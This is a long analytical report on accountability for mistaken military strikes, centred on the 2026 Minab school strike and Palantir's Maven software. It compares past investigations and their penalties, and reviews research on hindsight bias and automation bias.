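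Bloomberg's September sources were involved in the inquiry, so they had a better view of the evidence. Their account is mostly compatible with Semafor's, though the two seem to conflict. Blaming overreliance on Maven means blaming the staff who relied on it, or the commanders who trained them and set their pace, unless the software or its maker gave them reason to expect a check that did not exist. Patriot crews also relied too much on their system in 2003, and the British board blamed their training. The equivalent evidence for Minab, none of which is public, would be the manuals, the training courses and whatever Palantir's staff told users about what Maven checked.

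Time pressure makes blame harder still to divide. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each package of intelligence. He also warned that design flaws can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. If commanders set a pace at which nobody could read the files properly, relying on Maven was less a personal failing than the only way to keep up. An inquiry that lists "overreliance" as a cause without stating how many minutes reviewers had for each target would leave out much of the explanation.

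Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts also said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Palantir put a school on the list. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint about overreliance, because a ranked list of targets may have made old records look more reliable than they were, whoever had to correct them. Both Palantir and the officials who bought the system have an interest in where the blame falls.

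### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The school was "clearly identifiable", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a repost of the UN's own news summary. The mission also found no evidence of any military use of the school. It is hard to dismiss the mission as sympathetic to Tehran, because the UN Human Rights Council created it in 2022 after a crackdown on protests in Iran, and its report of 17 September accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity.

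The UN-backed mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported. This means that the missiles hit what the planners had aimed at, but not necessarily that the planners knew children were inside. The conclusion is therefore compatible with Trump's statement in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school. The physical evidence for it is good. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, YAC News reported, and two missiles had struck the school. One missile could conceivably have strayed, but a guidance error is very unlikely to explain two hitting the same building.

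The mission's finding about what US commanders knew is harder to support. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States acted while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission interviewed 73 people and studied images and videos, but the US government did not answer its requests in June for information and meetings, so its evidence about the school is much better than its evidence about the commanders.

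If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed warnings, their account supplies much of what the mission lacked. But knowing that a list is old is different from knowing that a particular building on it may be a school. If one old record in 500 concealed a civilian building, the risk at any one target would be 0.2%, which a commander might think acceptable in a war, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian building across 1,000 such targets would be about 86%. Nobody has published the true error rate. Still, commanders who knew that many of their records were badly out of date had good reason to expect a mistake somewhere, even if they could not have said where, and they could have lowered the risk by checking.

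The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The Associated Press and UN News left this out of their accounts, and the American accounts of the error, which describe a fixed site on an old list, do not mention a commander. If this is correct, planners had a second reason for the attack besides the old database entry, and they may have had to act quickly before the commander left. Investigators would also have another source to examine.

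### What the changes to Maven imply

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The new features also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some users had wrongly believed that Maven was already doing something close to this.

The later improvement shows that Palantir could build the check within about seven months. It also suggests that the earlier Maven either lacked such a check or had a much weaker one. But it does not prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Palantir could also fairly say that the Pentagon had not asked for the check. Larry Lewis, who has advised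 the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians in AI tools "so they don't get them". On that view, the people who wrote the requirements are at least as responsible for the omission as the engineers.

The same source said the new features had already caught some anomalies. If so, the database still contained other doubtful records after Minab, and US forces had spent months attacking targets from it. The seriousness of the anomalies is unknown. Some may have been trivial, such as a misspelt name, but any that could have disqualified a target would be evidence that the school was not an isolated error.

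The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed another automatic check, in which software would compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would very probably have flagged the Minab school. But public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a clinic, so a mismatch should trigger a review rather than automatically cancel the strike. The check would also produce false alarms, which people would have to examine. A headquarters with one civilian-harm specialist and 1,000 targets to strike in a day would have trouble doing that, even with good software.

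The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, after the June reports of the database failures. The changes made public are mostly to software and do not address commanders who see a warning and go ahead. A new alert about an old record would have reached the same people who, by CNN's account, had already decided to ignore the existing alerts. A rule that blocks a strike until a named officer confirms what the building is now would address that more directly, and would leave a record of who confirmed it.

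### Why the inquiry is still unpublished

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and how it affected that target. CNN's sources said that officers finished these within a week of the Minab strike, and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

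They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an unwelcome answer. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had undercut Trump's claim that US strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the Pentagon had meant its separate investigation to replace the third stage because the case needed a body unconnected to the agencies involved in the strike.

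The official's argument has merit because the DIA oversees both the old targeting database and its delayed replacement, so its analysts would have been examining an error in their own agency's records. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named, but the report the general submitted in April went to Central Command, whose officers had approved the strike. The official's argument also counts against that arrangement. The Army's rule that commanders should hand inquiries into their own decisions to a superior may not have governed this investigation, but the reason for the rule applies here too.

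| Date in 2026 | Progress of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon announces an independent investigation |
| April | The investigating general submits a report to Central Command |
| 19 June | The investigation is reportedly in its final stages |
| 13 July | Senators demand the full report, a public version, a briefing and a plan to prevent a repeat, all by 20 July |
| September | Officials tell Bloomberg the report has been all but complete for months |
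| 26 November | The findings are still unreleased |

The June entry comes from KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The US official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. That is believable because the record had been wrong since at least 2017. The need to look further would justify continuing the investigation, but not withholding what investigators had already established. In other cases, commands have published a summary first and a fuller version later.

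The report was still unpublished three weeks after the midterm elections of 3 November. Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses, so the administration had a political reason to avoid bad news before the vote. No public evidence shows that anyone delayed the report for that reason. When Fox News asked Trump whether he would release it, he said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted that there could be "a conclusive report". He accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

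The secrecy may also have made it harder for the military to learn from the strike. Lewis's main worry about AI in targeting is that nobody will check afterwards whether it worked, in which case a military "can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". At Minab, investigators did interview service members about how the mistake happened, but Central Command then restricted the results to a handful of officers, according to CNN's sources. One source said the information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran, but they apparently could not read it.

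More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school. By late September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, saying the investigation was still open.

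## How often has anyone been punished?

Nine months after the Minab strike, no penalty is publicly known. That is normal for a US strike that kills civilians. Commanders punished people after some of the famous mistakes, but the large sets of military files, which mostly concern little-known strikes, contain almost no findings of wrongdoing.

### 1,311 files from the war against ISIS

The New York Times obtained the largest set of records through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits that it began in 2017. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. These were initial assessments of whether a US strike had harmed civilians. The military wrote at least 2,866 of them for that period, so the set covers less than half.

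Assessors accepted 216 of the reports as credible, or about one in six. Khan saw no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action in any file. One file mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement, involving the procedure for identifying a target. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases. Only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, which reprints Khan's reporting.

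If commanders had punished someone in one credible case out of 50, a random sample of 216 would have about a 1% chance of containing no such case. But the files are not a random sample, and a later penalty might appear only in someone's personnel record. More importantly, a first assessment isn't designed to determine who was at fault. At most 25 of the 216 cases led to a recommendation for an inquiry that could have done so. In the other 190 or so, the absence of punishment mostly means that nobody examined whether anyone deserved it.

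The assessors also had little evidence about what had gone wrong. They visited the strike site in one of 1,311 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. The forms had no boxes for particular causes, so nobody could easily count how often a factor such as software had contributed.

Khan's team visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. The military attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification in its records, but the team found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites they visited. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. Although the sites were not a random sample, the gap is large, and it affects blame because mistaking a family for fighters is someone's error. In more than half of the credible cases, the military recorded that civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was fired, which looks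 more like bad luck.

A full investigation did not necessarily lead to punishment. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 ISIS fighters. Their own investigators later accepted that seven to 24 civilians might have died "intermixed with the fighters", found no negligence, and called for no further action. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, so whoever judged the attackers' conduct was considering only a fraction of the harm.

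### Studies of full investigations

Researchers from Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict studied the more thorough kind of inquiry, reading 228 investigation reports from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015 and interviewing officers and officials. Investigators had visited the site in only 16% of cases. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* reports that investigators rarely explained why they had skipped such steps, and that commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

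The study's published summary does not give the share of cases involving violations or discipline. The researchers found that the military did not systematically pass on lessons. They also cited an unpublished Pentagon study of Afghanistan, which The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) describes. In 90% of the cases analysed in that study, the first damage assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. The 228 reports are a small part of the total, and they end in 2015, soon after the military began to rely more on short assessments.

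In a study by the research organisations RAND and CNA that Congress required, McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 officials, planners, operators and aid workers and examined the military's files and strike data. They did not set out to count punishments. They found that commands usually treated each investigation as unconnected to earlier ones, and that investigations carried "a stigma of wrongdoing". They recommended a standard operational report on civilian harm, separate from any investigation. This would probably help the military learn, since people describe their mistakes more freely when their careers aren't at stake, but it would not settle whether anyone had been negligent.

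Larry Lewis, a co-author of that study, says he has analysed thousands of strikes. In 2018 he worked on a review for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the final report left out almost all of his findings. He and a colleague wrote a dissenting footnote citing research finding that misidentification was one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in US operations. They warned that military reports would undercount misidentifications when few troops were on the ground, and Khan's site visits later supported this warning. Lewis told Schifrin and Rogin of PBS that he had seen the errors of the Kabul strike "over and over again", and gave Uruzgan as an earlier example. He said the military "seems to have amnesia". Outsiders can't check how often each error recurs, because some of the research, including a 2010 study of Afghanistan that he co-wrote, is not public.

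### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, ISIS was making its last stand at Baghuz, Syria, among tens of thousands of women and children. After Kurdish allies reported that they were under attack, a US special forces officer ordered an air strike, and a jet dropped three bombs on a crowd. The officer was relying on a drone's standard-definition camera and did not know that a high-definition drone nearby had shown women and children, according to Schogol (2021), in *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself*.

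The military first estimated that about 70 people had died. The unit that had ordered the strike carried out the only immediate assessment and judged the bombing lawful. An Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime, and an evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office found him credible, but their superiors resisted a criminal inquiry. A command investigation concluded that the strike was legitimate self-defence and recommended no discipline. The military adopted its recommendations to use high-definition video for similar strikes and to coordinate better with other surveillance aircraft.

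The New York Times revealed the case in November 2021. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then appointed General Michael Garrett to review both the strike and the investigation. Garrett had a team of 20, including four generals, and nearly three months to examine the files, according to U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). He found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he criticized the reporting. Common Dreams (2022) quotes him as concluding that "policy compliance deficiencies at multiple levels of command" had caused numerous delays. Someone involved in the original effort objected to the word "delayed", saying, "We believe there was no reporting."

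Nobody was disciplined for the 2019 Syrian strike. If several levels of command failed to follow policy, particular officers did not carry out their duties, but the two-page public summary names none of them. Garrett's team counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Chappell, in *Towards Accountability*, points out that the Pentagon reportedly classed every man killed as a combatant, armed or not, and did not explain how it had decided. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't check the count, on which the verdict partly depends.

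### Penalties in the best-known cases

The table compares the cases from earlier sections. The second column uses the five places of fault and follows the official inquiries' conclusions, whether or not they were right.

| Case | Main fault found | Software or equipment faulted? | Highest rank punished | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Operators | No, though the inquiry wanted display changes | Probably a lieutenant commander | Censure that lasted about two weeks |
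| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Intelligence | No, but databases were out of date | Senior CIA official | One mid-level dismissal; six warnings or reprimands |
| Sayd Alim Kalay, 2001 | Operators, by an unnamed official's account | No | None known | None known |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Procedures and training; equipment and software | Yes | None | None |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Operators | Only by a separate advisory panel | None | None |
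| Uruzgan, 2010 | Operators; command decisions | No | Senior brigade-level officer | Four reprimands, two admonishments |
| Hawija, 2015 | Intelligence | No | None known | None known |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Operators | Yes, as a contributing cause | General | Action against 16 people, including removal from command |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operators | No | Unclear | Prison for ten, with 13 years for the launcher's commander |
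| Kabul, 2021 | Operators; procedures | No | None | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Operators; command decisions | No | Major general | Two dismissals from post, three reprimands |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Command decisions | Yes | Not published | Undisclosed "accountability actions" |
| Pocheon, 2025 | Operators | Only minor failures | Head of air force operations command | One warning; two commanders removed; criminal cases against them and both pilots |
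| Minab, 2026 | Not published | Not published | None known | None known |

Leaving out Minab, the United States planned or carried out ten of these strikes, and at least five ended in some penalty. None of Khan's 216 credible cases did. The table probably overstates how often the military punishes mistaken strikes, because it includes only strikes with a public report, and a strike that hits a foreign embassy or kills a charity's staff brings pressure for both a report and punishment. For the same reason, the three foreign cases, all of which ended in penalties, don't show that Iran, Israel and South Korea are generally stricter than the United States.

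However, attention doesn't guarantee a penalty. The Kabul and Hawija strikes were front-page news, but nobody is known to have been punished for either. The deaths of allied airmen in 2003 also led to no penalty.

Penalties went to people who had fired the weapon, approved or supervised the attack, or prepared the target. There is no public record of a penalty for designing, buying or maintaining faulty equipment, even after the three strikes where the main inquiry criticised the equipment. Two of those strikes, Kunduz and the Gettysburg, still led to action against crews or commanders, so faulty equipment doesn't reliably protect its users from punishment, though three cases are too few to support a broader conclusion.

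Senior officers were sometimes punished, but in the Israeli and South Korean cases the generals received only reprimands or a warning, while people below them received heavier penalties.

### The "honest mistake"

The US military does not regard the low number of penalties as a failure. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that an honest mistake on a strike "taken with the best available information" was not in itself cause for discipline. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability". This position has a sound basis, because soldiers have to act on incomplete information, sometimes to save their own side. An officer who expected punishment for every wrong guess might hesitate when delay would also kill people. Punishing sincere errors could also teach crews to hide them.

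Lewis answers that negligence means a lack of care, and that repeating a mistake the military has made many times before suggests a lack of care. He was less interested in punishing "the trigger pullers" than in punishing the senior leaders who had overseen a flawed process for years. General Kenneth McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, who headed the two commands, denied to PBS that the problems were systemic. McKenzie said combat was "inherently messy". But Lewis had watched the same special operations unit take great care in some periods and much less in others, and he thought the difference came from how strongly its commanders stressed protecting civilians. If he is right, the messiness of combat can't explain all of the deaths.

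Schogol complains instead that the military tends to use its investigations to clear senior leaders and sometimes to shift the blame to their subordinates. He chose examples that support this charge, including an ambush in Niger and a virus outbreak on an aircraft carrier, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is.

The "honest mistake" defence is a reasonable rule for deciding cases, but someone has to establish that the mistake was honest and that the information used was the best available. The military seldom did so in the cases Khan reviewed. At Baghuz, another drone's video contained better information. An officer who didn't know about that video may not be at fault, but that doesn't explain why he didn't have it.

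### Fewer people to investigate

The Baghuz and Kabul strikes helped persuade Austin to order the 2022 civilian-harm plan, which was supposed to improve investigations and spread their lessons. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly met seven of the plan's eleven objectives, and its casualty database was due to open that October. In February, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the civilian protection centre. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the work had largely stopped. The Army stopped funding the database and instructors for "red teams", groups that challenge a plan's assumptions and can help prevent mistaken identifications.

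The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. The Joint Staff replied that its components still met their legal duties, but offered no new evidence. Just Security went further and wrote that the Pentagon is violating the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

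Some of the remaining staff have turned to software. The centre developed an AI assistant that analyses data about the civilians in an area during operations. Turse reported that it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. The assistant could help prevent a bad strike, but it is not a substitute for questioning a crew about why they fired.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) made the backlog public in August 2026. By 1 February, Central Command had found that three of its strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had harmed civilians, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents there. Investigators did not visit the sites of the three strikes or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. For one of the three, a strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 people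 killed and 47 injured, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The official total of 153 deaths is correct only if the table is right.

Central Command took about nine months to finish those three assessments. At that rate, the other 15 would take almost four years. The command's civilian-harm team is down to one person. An official told The Intercept that the backlog would probably last several years, and that the Iran war would add far more cases than Yemen had (*New Pentagon Report Claims U.S. Killed No Civilians in Boat Strikes*, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators that US forces had fired 13,629 munitions in that war and that he had one active civilian-casualty investigation.

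## Do investigations blame the nearest person too readily?

In the strikes compared so far, no known penalty went to anyone for designing or buying the equipment. One explanation is that investigators start at the explosion, work back until they reach someone who made a mistake, and stop there. If so, automation will make blame less fair, because the person at the end of the process will control less and less of it.

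### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of a highly automated system can take the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had limited control over it. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring computers had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the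 nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish also describes how certification rules can produce this result. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Once it has done that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. The Navy's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" on the Vincennes had much the same effect.

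She does not claim that operators are blameless. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators had no way to see the fault, and the press blamed the computer. She expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents in which the operator could tell something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. That description fits several of the strikes. But she chose her cases to illustrate an idea and was writing about public perceptions of blame, so her cases cannot show how often military investigators blame operators too readily.

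### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Investigators know the outcome of the strike, which affects their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%. Readers who were told that the British had won judged that the same events had made a British victory about 57% likely. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed outcome bias by asking people to judge a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. People rated the surgeon's thinking as worse when the patient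 died, although the odds were the same.

An experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) is closer to a military inquiry, because it concerned negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others saw similar evidence after a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to counter the bias did not help.

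Another problem is that military inquiries rarely examine successes. If a crew takes the same shortcut on 500 quiet nights and kills someone on the next, investigators look only at the last night. Outcome bias can also protect people from blame. If the white Corolla in Kabul had contained a bomb, the analysts would probably have been praised for their reasoning about the driver's careful handling of a package, although that reasoning would have been no sounder.

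A rough way to correct for both biases is to ask whether the conduct would have deserved criticism if the target had been hostile. The South Korean pilot who reported seeing the target when he had not would still have broken the rules if his bombs had landed on the range. But a crew's decision to discount one odd reading among several normal ones might seem reasonable if the target had been hostile.

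### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying 26 people, including American, British, French and Turkish officers, through the no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. Two US Air Force F-15s were sweeping the zone for Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was flying over Turkey, and its crew were supposed to warn the fighters about anything in their way. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot both down, killing everyone aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, examined how the Air Force had investigated the deaths.

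The pilots got conflicting evidence from their equipment. When the lead pilot sent the helicopters an encrypted IFF query, he got a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. Nobody has established why the reply failed. Meanwhile, the AWACS was receiving friendly returns from the helicopters, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to distinguish them. The lead pilot twice reported an unknown contact, and no controller mentioned the Black Hawks.

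The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters once and looked at them for three or four seconds. He asked his wingman to confirm that they were Hinds, and the wingman radioed "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

The one-second reply shows how hindsight works. Anyone who knows that the helicopters were American sees it as a brief correct reading. But the pilot then got several seconds of contrary readings, and he later called the reply an "anomaly". His failure to ask for guidance, however, would have been a breach even if the helicopters had been Iraqi. Standing orders required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft they intercepted to an officer aboard the AWACS, who could call off an attack.

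### An inquiry that began at the top

The Air Force's accident board interviewed 137 witnesses in six weeks. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, its president, Major General James Andrus, traced the shootdown to a chain of events that began with a breakdown in clear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the pilots' misidentification. The chain also included poor integration of Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations and an AWACS crew commander who was not currently qualified, having flown one sortie in three months.

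GAO thought the board had been too lenient with the pilots in some respects. The board's report did not discuss their duty to contact the officer on the AWACS, and it wrongly said he had no authority over the encounter. The board's legal adviser explained that operations had deteriorated so far that making this contact "may not have been common practice". But about a week before the encounter, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, the director of air operations had told their representative that they must follow the rules. The board did not know this.

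The board was too lenient with the pilots who fired, and it was also too hard on the helicopter crews over one failed IFF query. Andrus attributed the failure to a wrong code in the helicopters. A later Air Force analysis found that the lead pilot's equipment, with the settings he described, should have displayed a reply whatever the code.

Military authorities investigated 14 officers for possible offences. The table gives the main results.

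| Officer | Part in the shootdown | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Misidentified the helicopters and fired | No charge; reprimand |
| F-15 wingman | Fired without having identified them | Charges of negligent homicide and dereliction, later dropped; reprimand |
| AWACS senior director | Supervised the controllers | Court-martial for dereliction; acquitted |
| Four others on the AWACS | Commanded the crew, controlled aircraft or represented headquarters | Dereliction charges that did not reach trial; reprimands |
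| Task force commander, a brigadier general | Ran the whole operation | Letter of admonition; move to a non-command post |

The only officer to stand trial, Captain Jim Wang, had neither fired a missile nor identified a target. At his trial he argued that his screen had not shown the helicopters as friendly. The AWACS officers and the pilots may have been treated differently partly because of who handled each case. The command that investigated the AWACS officers took new testimony and flew in an AWACS aircraft, and 48 witnesses appeared at the hearing on the charges. The pilots' wing commander examined their conduct using the accident board's interviews and gathered no new evidence. At the wingman's hearing, the government called only the lead pilot, who testified under immunity.

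GAO found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced these decisions, but the Pentagon would not let it interview the officers who made them. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff imposed further measures, barring both pilots from flying for three years and three AWACS officers, including Wang, from controlling aircraft for at least three years. Two generals also received critical letters in their records.

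This is at best a partial example of a crumple zone. The official explanation began with headquarters, and the lead pilot, who was closest to the error, was not charged. But the heaviest career penalties went mostly to the crews.

### How sensible local habits drifted apart

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, re-examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He found what he called "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and nothing goes wrong until the groups depend on each other to follow the rules as written.

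Leveson, Allen and Storey reached a similar view in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by asking which controls at each level, from the cockpit to the regional command, should have prevented the shootdown and why they did not. Several of the habits they describe made sense individually.

| Local practice | Why it seemed reasonable | Effect on 14 April |
|---|---|---|
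| Helicopters could enter the zone before the fighters had swept it | They flew to a town just inside the zone all the time | Nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exception |
| One AWACS controller kept the helicopters instead of handing them over at the border | They usually stayed near it | The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were deep inside |
| Helicopters stayed on the outer radio frequency | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios | They could not hear the fighters discussing them |
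| The AWACS crew removed the helicopter symbol when the signal faded | They did not want to send headquarters a false position | Nothing on the screen reminded them of the flight |
| An F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' schedules for itself | Its jets sometimes flew low | The task force commander, who flew with that squadron, assumed the F-15 pilots had the schedules too |

The two accounts differ over details that affect blame. Snook traced the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal that had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not normally hand helicopters over, so a working terminal might have changed nothing. They are also more cautious about why the pilots fired so quickly. Snook pointed to reflexes that fighter training instils. The task force commander suspected rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who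 were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and had made the operation's only previous kill. Nobody can be sure of the reason, because the pilots were facing possible homicide charges when they gave their explanations.

Drift explains well why no one warned the pilots, but it poorly explains why they attacked after so brief a look. The helicopters were slow and were not threatening anyone, and the mission director thought the fighters had time to leave, refuel and return before the helicopters could leave the zone. Leveson and colleagues said their aim was to understand the accident and not to assign blame, so their account of its causes does not excuse the attack.

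Signs of the drift were also visible. Helicopter crews had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radars onto them. The task force commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, and the commander of the 17th Air Force had refused. The 17th Air Force's commander later became the disciplinary authority for both the pilots and the task force commander. Whether or not the same person still held the post, that headquarters was judging a case in which its own refusal was part of the background.

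### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Accepting a machine's error is weak evidence that an operator was careless if most careful people would have accepted it too. In an early laboratory study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments that they knew were reliable showed it was wrong.

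Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Participants were also more willing to change their answers when they read that the adviser, human or AI, was competent or well tested.

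Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) resembled a strike more closely. The experimenters first showed participants pictures of civilians and the damage from drone strikes so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

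Training helps less than one might hope. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training in AI, to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73%, while those given sound advice scored 85%. The doctors knew their subject and had time to think, but they still missed many of the errors.

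None of these studies used military crews in combat, who might be more careful because lives are at stake or less careful because they are tired and frightened. The experiments support clearing the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, since the Army had taught them to trust the system and they had a minute to decide. The experiments also strengthen the case against commanders, who decide how much training staff get. Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could leave staff trusting it more than they should.

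But people did catch some errors, and if a third of participants resist bad advice, an investigator can reasonably ask what the others missed. The answer is more likely to justify retraining than punishment, unless the operator skipped a quick check.

### How observers divide blame between a person and a machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested an idea very close to Elish's. People read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a computer shared control. When only one of the two made a mistake, readers put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, readers blamed the machine less than the human. The bias therefore appeared only when both were at fault, which is also the most common kind of case in military inquiries. An example would be a Patriot battery with poor software and a crew that fires too soon.

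James Igoe Walsh (2015) found a more reassuring result in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human input. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when such weapons were used, and they also held the designers and programmers responsible. The two results are compatible, because people can blame a driver who is in the car, but when no operator is present they turn to leaders, designers and programmers.

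A person in the targeting chain adds a check but, if that reading is right, may also make it easier for everyone else to escape attention. Neither experiment tested trained investigators, who follow rules and have weeks to study the evidence, so the effect on real inquiries could be smaller.

### The case for blaming people

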